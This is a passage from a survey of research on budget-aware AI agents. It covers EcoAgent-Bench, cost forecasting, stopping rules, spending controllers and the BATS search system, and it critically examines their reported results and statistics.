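EcoAgent-Bench has much larger price differences, and its tools are not interchangeable. Wu, Gong and colleagues, who work at the software company Atlassian, adapted its 304 tasks from three existing sets of questions: GAIA, which tests general-purpose assistants, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The agent sees a budget and these prices, in abstract units:

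| Tool | Price |
|---|---|
| Inspect a tool | 4 |
| Search for tools | 8 |
| Keyword search in local documents | 18 |
| Read a document | 22 |
| Broader web search | 70 |
| Deep research, in which another agent searches repeatedly | 260 |
| Page a human expert | 520 |

For tasks that involve a choice of model, a separate scale makes the stronger model eight times as expensive as the weaker one.

Wu, Gong and colleagues' utility function is the one described earlier: a reward $R$ for a correct answer, minus $\lambda$ times the cost. Any run that exceeds the budget has a value of minus infinity. A rule for buying deep research follows from this. If the purchase would raise the chance of a correct answer from $p$ to $q$, it is worthwhile when it fits within the budget and

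$$R\,(q-p) > 260\,\lambda$$

With $R = 1000$ and $\lambda = 1$, deep research has to raise the chance of success by more than 26 percentage points. The agent can read the 260 from the price list, but it has to estimate $p$ and $q$ from the available evidence.

The tasks fall into five families.

| Family | Tasks | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation questions | 115 | Buy deep research, because the cheap sources lack a necessary fact |
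| Model-choice questions | 100 | Use the stronger model for half of them and the weaker one for the rest |
| Cheap questions | 72 | Answer from an ordinary search |
| Unanswerable questions | 10 | Look at the evidence, then decline to answer |
| GAIA questions with attachments | 7 | Use the stronger model for four and the weaker one for three |

Wu, Gong and colleagues checked that the labels were right. For each escalation question, a scripted agent with only cheap tools had to fail and one that bought deep research had to succeed. They counted a model-choice question as needing the stronger model only if the weaker one failed all three times and the stronger one usually succeeded.

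One escalation question, with a budget of 480 units, is about which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. A script that buys deep research finds the answer, Marvel, for 322 units, while a script that uses only cheap tools fails. One cheap question, with a budget of 90 units, is about who introduced a fourteenth-century system of musical notation. The cheap-tools script finds the answer, John Kukuzelis, for 82 units. The deep-research script also finds it, but spends 364 units, about four times the budget.

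### The economic-consistency score

A task counts as a success if the agent answers correctly, looks at the required evidence and stays within budget. Averaged over all 304 tasks, this measure rewards agents that always escalate. Wu, Gong and colleagues show this with two scripts that always buy the expensive option and succeed on 76.3% and 73.0% of tasks. The scripts read the correct answer from the answer key as soon as they reach a tool that could supply it, so they test only the effect of the purchasing rule.

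To expose such one-sided rules, Wu, Gong and colleagues divide the families into two groups. The upgrade group contains the escalation, model-choice and GAIA questions, 222 in all, and the save group contains the 82 cheap and unanswerable questions. The economic-consistency score is the lower of the two success rates:

$$\text{Econ} = \min(\text{Up}, \text{Save})$$

| Agent or script | Upgrade group | Save group | All tasks | Economic consistency | Average cost |
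|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always escalates | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% | 335 |
| Script that always escalates and retries | 100% | 0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 441 |
| Script that uses cheap tools first | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 23.9% | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% | 207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% | 268 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 97 |

The first script's average is high because most of the tasks are in the upgrade group. It succeeds on all 222 tasks in that group and on 10 of the 82 in the save group, for a total of 232 out of 304. If the two groups were the same size, it would have scored 56%.

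However, economic consistency penalizes needless escalation only where it breaks the budget. In 53 of the 222 upgrade tasks, the weaker model is good enough but the budget also covers the stronger one, so an agent that pays eight times what it needs to still succeeds. This is how the scripts reach 100% in this group.

The three language-model agents in the table did badly in both groups, for different reasons. Claude Sonnet exceeded the budget on 74% of the cheap questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99%. These budgets are tight. In the notation example, one web search and one document cost 92 units against a budget of 90, and going over by two units counts as a failure just as going over by 200 does. GPT-5.4 spent an average of 97 units, less than half of Claude Sonnet's average, but rarely succeeded. Its cost per solved task was about 2,500 units, compared with about 860 for Claude Sonnet.

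Four other agents, which worked in a folder of files through a command line, scored much higher. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached an economic consistency of 53.6% with Opus 4.8, and Codex reached 49.5% with GPT-5.5. These scores don't show that the agents economized, because the agents saw a different price list and the harness did not record which priced actions they chose. Wu, Gong and colleagues computed a cost afterwards from the running time and the number of files the agent had created or changed. No run reached the limit on that cost, so "success within budget" meant only a correct answer. Claude Code's 96% in the save group shows that it could answer those questions, but not whether it economized.

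### What agents buy with a larger budget

Wu, Gong and colleagues tested whether agents adjust their purchases to the budget by giving GPT-5.4 the 115 escalation questions at three budgets. Deep research and the steps around it cost about 322 units, so the agent could not afford it at a budget of 202 but could at 370 and 644. It correctly bought deep research in none of the 115 runs at 202, then bought it in one run at 370 and three at 644.

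They also gave three models the 72 cheap questions, where deep research is never necessary.

| Budget | Average cost, GPT-5.4 | Average cost, Claude Sonnet | Average cost, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini runs with deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 34 | 122 | 116 | 1 (1.4%) |
| 240 | 62 | 161 | 191 | 1 (1.4%) |
| 480 | 90 | 191 | 248 | 14 (19.4%) |

All three agents spent more when their budgets were larger. GPT-5.4's spending rose from 34 to 90 units, but it never bought deep research, and Claude Sonnet bought it only once. At the highest budget, Gemini's average cost rose by 57 units, about 47 of which came from 13 additional purchases of deep research. Wu, Gong and colleagues describe the agents' sensitivity to the budget as "weak or misdirected", because GPT-5.4 hardly ever bought the research it needed, while Gemini bought research unnecessarily.

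The evidence against GPT-5.4 is harder to interpret than it appears, because the model called no tool in 64% to 79% of its runs on the escalation questions. An agent that answers or gives up immediately never compares a cheap source with an expensive one. GPT-5.4 may have tried to answer from memory (HotpotQA has been public since 2018), or it may have handled this harness badly. Wu, Gong and colleagues do report that it guessed from memory on the cheap questions.

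The result is weaker but still holds if we count only the runs that used tools. About 24 to 41 of the 115 runs at each budget did so, which means GPT-5.4's three purchases of deep research at the highest budget amount to between 7% and 13% of those runs. That is still very low for questions that only deep research could settle. But this doesn't show that the price put the agent off, because the experiment had no comparison in which deep research was free. If GPT-5.4 also ignored free deep research, the failure would have nothing to do with weighing costs.

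Each model also ran only once per question at each budget. With so few purchases, a difference as large as that between zero and three would occur by chance about one time in four, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether GPT-5.4 responded to the budget. Gemini's increase from one purchase to 14 is much too large to be chance variation across questions, although repeated runs would estimate its size better.

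Whether Gemini's extra purchases were mistakes depends on what unspent budget is worth. Each one wastes 260λ under the utility function, but the success measure in the table of scores gives no credit for unspent money, so an agent with 480 units loses nothing by checking an answer it already has. Many users would regard a budget as a ceiling and prefer the agent to return what it doesn't need, but the agent can't infer that from a budget figure alone.

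### Judging whether the evidence is enough

A second experiment avoids the problem of agents that never use their tools. *When Knowledge Is Not Free* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models that answered questions by buying passages one at a time. Passages from open sources such as Wikipedia were free, ordinary web pages cost 1 unit, and professional or restricted sources cost 4. For medical questions, the most expensive group also included textbooks. After each passage, the agent could answer or buy another from any price group. Answers were scored by F1, which measures their overlap with the correct answer on a scale up to 100. Raising the budget from 20 to 30 units had these effects on 100 general and 100 medical questions.

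| Model and questions | Cost at budget 20 | Cost at budget 30 | F1 at budget 20 | F1 at budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general | 0.50 | 1.06 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 5.08 | 4.72 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 13.47 | 15.54 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 18.39 | 27.01 | 60.0 | 56.0 |

On medical questions, Llama used about nine tenths of its budget at both levels, while Qwen's spending hardly changed and its answers were at least as good. Llama's extra spending did not visibly improve its answers, and it may not have made them worse, since all the changes in F1 are within the margin of error of about 9 points either way. Wu, Yang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is estimating whether the evidence is sufficient. This fits Gemini's behavior on the cheap questions, since an agent that can't tell when it has enough evidence will tend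 to keep buying more while it can afford to.

Price is a poor substitute for judging whether a source is useful. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested five fixed rules for filling the model's context with up to 30 passages under a budget, using five sets of questions. With Qwen3-8B, only 6 of the 25 combinations of rule and question set did best at the largest budget. On one set of medical questions, choosing the most relevant passages that fit the budget scored 84 at a budget of 5 and 79 at a budget of 30. However, a language model assigned the prices according to how hard each website probably was to access, so the experiment doesn't establish that expensive commercial sources are poor value.

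To choose tools well, an agent needs to know their costs as well as how useful they are. *Scores Are Not Decisions* proves this for the simple case in which the benefits of different tools add up. In that case, the agent should use every tool whose benefit per unit of cost is at least a threshold $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.15, a database costs 5 units and would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.5, and a web search costs 1 unit and would raise it by 0.2. The agent should use the search, which gives 0.2 per unit, but not the database, which gives only 0.1 per unit even though its total benefit is larger. Benefits often don't add up, though. If a question requires two facts, finding one may be worth nothing until the agent has the other. The escalation questions in EcoAgent-Bench have this structure.

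The agent's confidence in its own answer matters too. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) covers the simplest case, in which the agent may look something up once before answering, and doing so multiplies the reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. Looking it up pays when

$$\gamma\,p_{\text{ret}} \ge p_{\text{da}}$$

where $p_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance of a correct answer after the search and $p_{\text{da}}$ is the chance without it. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a search would make the agent right 80% of the time, it should search only if its own chance is 72% or less. An agent that is right 50% of the time but puts its chance at 90% will skip a search it should have made, however well it does the arithmetic. (Rules for when to stop after several searches build on the same comparison.)

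CostBench requires no such estimate, because an agent can find the cheapest route by adding up costs before its first call. EcoAgent-Bench requires both skills, as GPT-5.4's run on the Marvel question illustrates. The agent searched the local documents and the web, spent 228 of its 480 units and then declined to answer. Deep research cost 260 units, and it had 252 left. Declining was the only choice within budget, because the agent had bought cheaper searches first without keeping enough in reserve for deep research.

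## Estimating the remaining cost and deciding when to stop

As with deep research, any call is worth making when its expected gain exceeds its price, and an agent should stop when no remaining call meets that test. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 dollars to the user and a search costs 10 cents. If the next search would raise the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%, the gain is 20 cents and the agent should search. If the one after that would raise it only to 63%, the gain is 6 cents and the agent should answer. Money already spent doesn't affect this comparison, because the agent can't get it back, but it does reduce the remaining budget.

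This rule needs an adjustment for work that has no value until it is finished. A half-repaired program is usually worth nothing to the user, so each call on the way to a repair would look like a waste if the agent judged it alone. The agent has to judge the rest of the task as a whole, and continue if

$$p\,V > \mathbb{E}[\text{remaining cost}]$$

where $V$ is the value of the finished task and $p$ is the chance that the agent will finish it successfully. If a repair is worth 2 dollars, the chance is 60% and the agent expects to spend another dollar, then continuing is worth 1.20 dollars and the agent should go on. At a 40% chance, continuing is worth only 80 cents and the agent should stop. (This slightly undervalues continuing, because the agent can still give up later if the work goes badly.)

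An agent can make the wrong decision by misjudging either the remaining cost or its chance of success. When its true chance is 40%, it will wrongly continue if it underestimates the remaining cost at 50 cents, or if it forecasts the cost correctly but believes its chance is 60%.

### Forecasting the cost

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested whether coding agents can predict their own token use before they start a task. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In separate runs, each model inspected the code with its usual tools and predicted how many tokens each stage of the repair would take, without fixing the bug.

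The forecasts were only loosely related to actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output tokens, which accounted for about 15% of the variation between tasks. Forecasts of input tokens were worse for nearly every model, and all the models tended to underestimate both kinds.

Input tokens are hard to forecast because the model rereads its history on every call. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an identity: if one stretch of work adds $g$ tokens to the history and $n$ calls follow it, those calls together read an extra $n \times g$ tokens. A 5,000-token test log with 20 calls remaining therefore adds 100,000 input tokens, although most of them may be cached and billed at a lower rate. To forecast that figure, the agent has to know how many calls it will make after reading the log.

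Some of the variation also can't be predicted at the start. In the runs of Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of a model's four attempts at a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many as another on the same task. Forecasting a task's cost was itself more than twice as expensive as doing the task for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, but less than 6% as expensive for GPT-5.2.

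An agent might estimate its remaining cost better once it has seen part of the work. Ouyang and colleagues compared agents' own forecasts with those of a small external statistical program that learns from records of past runs and updates its forecast after every call. These are the average errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified.

| Forecaster | Error before the run | Error during the run |
|---|---|---|
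| The agent itself | 152,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |
| Statistical program | 144,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |

Before the run, the program has almost no advantage over the agent, which suggests there is little information to use. During the run it does much better than the agent, so the history must contain evidence that the agent doesn't use well. The program's most useful clues include the length of the last input, the number of items left in the agent's plan, and the number of calls made without progress.

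The agents were also too sure of their forecasts. Their ranges should have contained the true figure 90% of the time, but contained it only 52.7% of the time for forecasts made before the run and 77.0% for those made during it. The program's ranges contained it 82.0% and 91.2% of the time, respectively, partly because they were wider.

This comparison somewhat favors the program, because it had trained on other runs by the same model on the same benchmark. On a new kind of task, its errors during the run were 47% larger than the agents'. After it had trained on 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 15% smaller than theirs.

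### Replaying a run and asking for a verdict

Lin and colleagues tested forecasts of success as well as cost. They recorded an agent working on a task without a budget constraint. Then, for every turn except the last, they gave the same model the history up to that point, the budget and the usage so far, and asked whether it could still finish within the budget. The model had to answer with either a range for the remaining cost or the word "impossible". Because they asked these questions after the run, the tokens used to answer them don't add to the run's cost.

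If a run succeeded and really had $R$ tokens to go, a range from $L$ to $H$ scores

$$S = \mathbb{I}(L \le R \le H)\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{H-L}{R}\right)$$

so it has to contain the true figure, and it earns more the narrower it is. Suppose 1,000 tokens remained.

| Forecast | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | 0.9 | Contains 1,000 and is 100 wide |
| 800 to 1,100 | 0.7 | Contains 1,000 and is 300 wide |
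| 400 to 1,500 | 0 | Contains 1,000 but is wider than 1,000 |
| 700 to 990 | 0 | Misses by 10 |
| Impossible | 0 | The run succeeded |

The score becomes stricter towards the end of a run. With 200 tokens left, a range 300 tokens wide scores 0 even if it contains the true figure.

The five models worked in four environments. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the agent has 2,500 tokens to push boxes onto targets. In Search-R1, it has 3,500 tokens to answer questions that require several facts. The other two were SWE-bench and the simulated warehouse described earlier, which limits money, time and storage. A warehouse run doesn't naturally end in a pass or fail, so Lin and colleagues gave each finished run a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs had met them.

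The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved and, for successful runs, the share of its ranges that contained the true remaining cost ("hits").

| Model | SWE-bench solved | Hits | Search-R1 solved | Hits | Sokoban solved | Hits | Warehouse hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 75.8% | 23.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 71.1% | 36.5% | 51.6% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
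| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 53.9% | 20.7% | 39.1% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 68.0% | 21.4% | 35.2% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Agents that solve more tasks aren't reliably better at forecasting their remaining cost. On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most tasks, but GPT-5.2, which solved far fewer, gave the best ranges. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness.

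That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the paper variously describes it as the correlation between success and hits, between success and correct verdicts on whether the task was still feasible, and between hits and feasibility verdicts. Recomputing the two correlations with success from the published results gives about 0.45 for each. Only 15 combinations of model and environment have a success rate, so the true value could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.8. Both correlations disappear without Qwen, which is poor at nearly everything here. This supports the view that among strong models, skill at a task is a poor predictor of skill at forecasting its cost.

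### Optimism and late warnings

All five models were too optimistic. In each of the 20 combinations of model and environment, they underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models came closest to an even balance.

This one-sidedness is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the low hit rates are. The instructions asked for a range "as tight as possible" that still covered the true cost, without saying how often it should. An agent could reasonably have given narrow ranges and accepted frequent misses, but that wouldn't explain why most of the misses were on the low side.

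On runs that eventually failed, the models were also late to predict failure. After 60% of the budget was gone, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that most of their models used more tokens on the 100 tasks that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Harder tasks may need more work, which could explain why there was a difference but not why it varied so much between models on the same tasks.

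Seeing more of a run didn't always improve feasibility verdicts. Lin and colleagues compared verdicts from the first turn with those from all turns, using a score that gives equal weight to detecting feasible and impossible tasks. Gemini's score on Sokoban rose from 40.0% to 61.9%, while Qwen's on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%. In the warehouse, they compared the agents' forecasts with a simple extrapolation, which multiplies the average cost per turn so far by the number of turns left. The agents were usually better at forecasting storage, but the extrapolation was often about as good at forecasting money.

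Even a perfect forecaster would lose points in this test, because "impossible" is scored as the only right answer when a run failed from a given point, although another attempt from the same point might have succeeded. The results may also understate what the models could do with more reasoning, since GPT-5.2 had its reasoning turned off and the others used their low reasoning settings.

### Stopping at the first warning

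Poor forecasts can still be useful if the warnings are mostly right. Lin and colleagues calculated the effect of having a program end each run the first time the model answered "impossible". Depending on the model, this would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All failed runs |
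|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 28.2% |

The savings are this large despite late recognition of failure for two reasons. First, the policy needs only one warning to stop a run, even if the model calls the task feasible on the turns before and after it. Second, the warehouse raises the total for every model. A warehouse run counts as a failure if it missed a target the researchers assigned afterwards, and some of those targets were so far out of reach that a model could often reject them early.

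The policy also does the most damage in the warehouse. GPT-5.2 answered "impossible" 176 times there on runs that met their targets. Lin and colleagues asked about ten times per run, so those answers came from at least 18 of the 64 successful runs, which the policy would have stopped. The overall loss is only a few percentage points because it averages the warehouse with environments where false alarms were rare.

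The results on SWE-bench are more encouraging. The policy would have saved 7% to 51% of the tokens on failed runs, and there were no false alarms at the 512 points sampled for each of the five models. However, each model had only 18 to 40 failed runs, and the policy would have stopped only 5 to 12 of them.

Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $1 each and half fail. Saving 64% on the failures saves $32. If the policy also loses 4.2 successes, it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $7.60, and many software repairs are worth more than that. The reported savings also leave out the tokens used to ask the model for a verdict on every turn. These could cancel much of the benefit in Sokoban, where a whole run has only 2,500 tokens and a single reply can use up to 800.

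### Who approves more spending

Agents asked whether to extend their own budget usually do. After its token meter had no visible effect, Ramp made GPT-5.4 choose between getting more tokens and ending the run whenever it reached 50,000 tokens. The agent approved more tokens 97% of the time when approval was the default and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally.

An 18-point difference from wording alone suggests that the decision didn't depend firmly on the state of the work. But the high approval rates don't show that the agent misjudged its chances. Its instructions were to fix the bug, and more tokens cost it nothing, so under the rule at the start of this section, any chance of success justified continuing. Ramp makes a similar point when it describes denial as self-sabotage from the agent's position.

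Ramp then gave the decision to a separate model, the controller, and scored each choice. The controller earned 1 point for approving a run that went on to succeed, nothing for approving one that failed, and half a point for denying. It should therefore approve exactly when the chance of success is above one half. It received the task and a record of the tokens used, files changed, tests run and commands executed, but not the coding agent's opinion of its own progress. Ramp tested six controllers on the 100 runs mentioned earlier. Granting more tokens was the right decision for half of those runs, so always approving, always denying and flipping a coin would each be right about 50% of the time.

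| Controller | Record only | Told that about half succeed | Told the chance for this task | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 52% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 56% | 100% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 60% | 100% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 62% | 100% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 61% | 100% | 90% | 34% |

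Given only the record, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did better than chance. The other four models scored within the range that coin flips would often produce on 100 tasks. Ramp gives no result for human reviewers or a statistical model, so it isn't clear how much better anyone could have done.

Ramp writes that four of the six controllers approved in almost every case and calls this a bias towards optimism. Its published accuracy figures contradict this. GPT-5.4, for example, was right on 58% of the 50 runs that deserved approval and 40% of the 50 that deserved denial, so it approved 29 of the first group and 30 of the second, or 59 of the 100 runs. The same calculation gives between 53 and 59 approvals for every controller.

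Requiring a higher estimated chance of success can correct a controller that is too optimistic but can tell good runs from bad ones. It wouldn't help a controller whose approvals are almost unrelated to how the run turns out, and the accuracy figures suggest that most of these controllers were of that kind.

Ramp also added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was always right in one condition and always wrong in the other. Most controllers followed it. GPT-5.4 mini did so 98% of the time when it was right and 94% of the time when it was wrong. The exception was Opus 4.6, which was affected much less. Following the advice wasn't necessarily foolish, since a controller with little idea of the answer has some reason to trust a colleague who might know more. But a confident sentence in the record could easily sway the decision, and a warning that the advice might be wrong helped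 only slightly.

### Supplying the odds

Every controller decided perfectly once it had the chance of success for the particular task. *Calibrate-Then-Act*, whose rule for a single optional search was described earlier, uses the same idea in a method where a separate procedure estimates the relevant probabilities and adds them to the agent's prompt before the agent decides what to do.

The simplest test is a version of Pandora's box, a classic problem in the economics of search. One of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box or first check whether a box has the prize, but each check multiplies the final reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. If $q$ is the chance that the likeliest remaining box has the prize, the value of the best decision with a set $S$ of boxes left is

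$$V(S) = \max\{\,q,\ \gamma\,(q + (1-q)\,V(S'))\,\}$$

where $S'$ is the set without that box. The first term is the value of committing now. The second is the value of checking, which either finds the prize or leaves the agent with the same problem and one box fewer.

In one example, the boxes have chances of 4%, 68% and 28%. Committing to the 68% box is worth 0.68. If the agent checks it and finds it empty, the 28% box becomes 87.5% likely, so checking is worth

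$$\gamma\,(0.68 + 0.32 \times 0.875) = 0.96\,\gamma$$

as long as the agent would then commit. At $\gamma = 0.2$ that is 0.192, and the agent should commit at once. At $\gamma = 0.8$ it is 0.768, and the agent should check first. The right decision therefore changes with the price even though the odds stay the same.

Qwen3-8B played 100 such games with and without the odds in its prompt, and with its reasoning on or off.

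| Odds in the prompt | Reasoning | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 11% | 0.441 |
| No | On | 23% | 0.476 |
| Yes | Off | 20% | 0.436 |
| Yes | On | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | – | 100% | 0.649 |

No agent can know which box to favour without the odds, so the 23% doesn't show poor reasoning. In the example with $\gamma = 0.2$, the model assumed that the boxes were equally likely and correctly worked out that it should guess at once. When it had the odds but didn't reason, it checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the third. After two checks, even a correct guess was worth only 0.04.

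### Estimating the odds for real tasks

The gains were much smaller when the odds had to be estimated. In a question-answering test with 1,000 questions, Qwen3-8B could answer from memory or run one search. The model's stated confidence was almost useless as a guide, because it differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. The researchers therefore fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into the expected share of correct answers, which reduced the gap to about 3 points.

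| Agent | Questions searched | Accuracy | Reward after search costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always searches | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Decides with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Decides with reasoning and corrected odds | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning increased the reward more than the corrected odds did. The odds mainly affected the agent's decisions about when to search. The agent with the odds searched more when searching was cheap and less when it was expensive, while the reasoning agent without them responded only weakly to the price.

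*Calibrate-Then-Act* reports the same change in behaviour in a coding experiment. The agent has to read a data file without knowing its separator, its quotation mark or whether the first row is a heading to skip. It can run a test that reveals one of these, or run its code and see whether it works, and either action carries a penalty. A tiny language model estimates the odds of each possible format from hints in the file name.

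Suppose that, as in one of the published examples, the likeliest options have chances of 85%, 59% and 61%. All three are right together about 30% of the time. In that example, each test multiplies the reward by 0.77, and running code costs as much as four tests. Testing everything and then running the code gives a reward of about 0.16. Running the code on the best guess, and testing everything only if it fails, gives about 0.15. But if running code costs only half as much as a test, the guess is better, at 0.51 against 0.40. (These figures assume that a failed attempt reveals nothing else about the file.)

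Without the odds in its prompt, the agent always tested before running code, regardless of the costs. It still did so after reinforcement learning, which trained it with a reward for correct answers minus those costs. With the odds in its prompt, it sometimes ran its code first, and did so more often when running code cost little.

Giving the agent the odds again raised the average reward only modestly, from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it. The improvement for the trained agent was statistically clear only when running code cost no more than a test. At three of the four price ratios, a fixed rule of trying the most likely format first did about as well as the trained agent with the odds.

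Wrong probability estimates can also hurt performance. When the researchers replaced the estimates with ones that gave a wrong option 95% probability, the trained agent's reward fell to 0.203, compared with 0.259 when it had no estimates. The agent acted on the wrong estimates, as the controllers did on a colleague's bad advice.

### Arithmetic or knowing the odds

These experiments suggest that models that reason before acting usually have more trouble estimating the odds than acting on them. Ramp's controllers went from near chance to perfect when they were given the probability, and Qwen3-8B went from 23% to 94% in the box game. Ramp's result is a fairly easy test of arithmetic, though, because the controller had what Ramp calls "perfect spend foresight" and only had to check whether the probability was above or below one half. The box game is harder because the agent has to work out what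 it would do after each possible result.

An agent that has the estimates it needs can still get the arithmetic wrong. With its reasoning off, Qwen3-8B played only 20% of the games correctly, even though it had all the odds it needed. This makes it harder to interpret the forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected from models with little or no reasoning, because some of the errors may come from failing to add up costs that the models could have estimated. The agent that overspent on Google's balance sheet only had to compare two numbers already in its context.

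A correct calculation only helps if the agent makes it at the right moment. Ramp's controllers and the box-playing agent were prompted to make a single decision and told its payoffs. An agent doing a repair is busy reading files and fixing errors, and has to notice for itself that it should stop and reconsider. None of these experiments measured how often an agent does that unprompted.

A program outside the agent could make the comparison on every turn and supply better forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues estimated the possible saving by replaying 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs on SWE-bench Verified. With stopping rules based on their program's forecasts, the runs used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than with a fixed limit, and the same share reached their recorded end. But a run can reach its end without fixing the bug, and the replay didn't measure how many tasks the agent solved. The program also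 forecasts only the cost, so the chance of success has to be estimated some other way.

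## Systems that plan or block spending during a run

Besides ending a run that is going badly, a program outside the agent can block a call that the budget doesn't cover, limit how often the agent uses each tool, or reject a call that the budget does cover because the rest of the agent's plan would cost too much. A less restrictive design gives the model a procedure for planning and checking its work but leaves spending decisions to the model.

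### Planning and checking by the model

Liu, Wang and colleagues built BATS (Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling), a system for agents that search the web, around their Budget Tracker. The harness counts searches and page views and stops the run at the limit. The model makes the other decisions, guided by instructions for planning and verification.

The planning instructions tell the agent to sort the clues in a question into broad ones, which can produce candidates, and narrow ones, which can confirm or rule out a candidate. In an invented example, a user wants the name of a novelist born in Lisbon in the 1950s whose second book has a chapter named after a river. The agent should start with the birthplace and profession, because it could spend many searches on the chapter title without finding a candidate. It keeps its plan as a tree of numbered steps, with a branch for each alternative lead.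 It marks each step as pending, done, failed or partly done, and records what it spent on that step. Failed steps stay in the tree so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

When the agent proposes an answer, the verification instructions have the model check it against each clue. If every clue fits, the model accepts the answer. If a few clues remain unconfirmed but the approach is sound and there is enough budget, it continues. If the answer contradicts a clue, or too little budget remains to fix the attempt, it switches to another approach. A summary of findings and mistakes then replaces the long history.

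By default, BATS keeps running after it accepts an answer. It stores the answer and starts a new attempt, repeating this until it reaches one of the limits. A model then picks the best of the accepted answers.

The table shows accuracy with limits of 100 searches and 100 page views. BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions about the Chinese web, and HLE-Search has 200 difficult academic questions that require searching.

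| Model | Agent | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Default | 12.6% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | BATS | 24.6% | 46.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Default | 9.7% | 26.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | BATS | 14.3% | 34.3% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Default | 12.2% | 29.1% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | BATS | 19.1% | 41.5% | 29.0% |

These large gains are expensive. On BrowseComp with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the default agent makes 14 searches per question and costs 9.9 cents, while BATS makes 87 searches and costs about $1.10. BATS is twice as accurate but costs eleven times as much, so each correct answer costs about $4.50 instead of 79 cents.

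Liu, Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe BATS as cost-effective, because they compare it with running the default agent repeatedly until the budget runs out and taking the most common answer. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate than this kind of voting at a similar or lower cost. The comparison is more useful to someone who has already decided to spend the whole budget than to someone who wants to save part of it.

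On BrowseComp, the Budget Tracker alone raises accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Adding planning and verification raises it to 18.7% if BATS stops at its first accepted answer, and using the remaining budget for further attempts raises it to 24.6%. So about half the total gain comes from continuing after BATS has accepted an answer.

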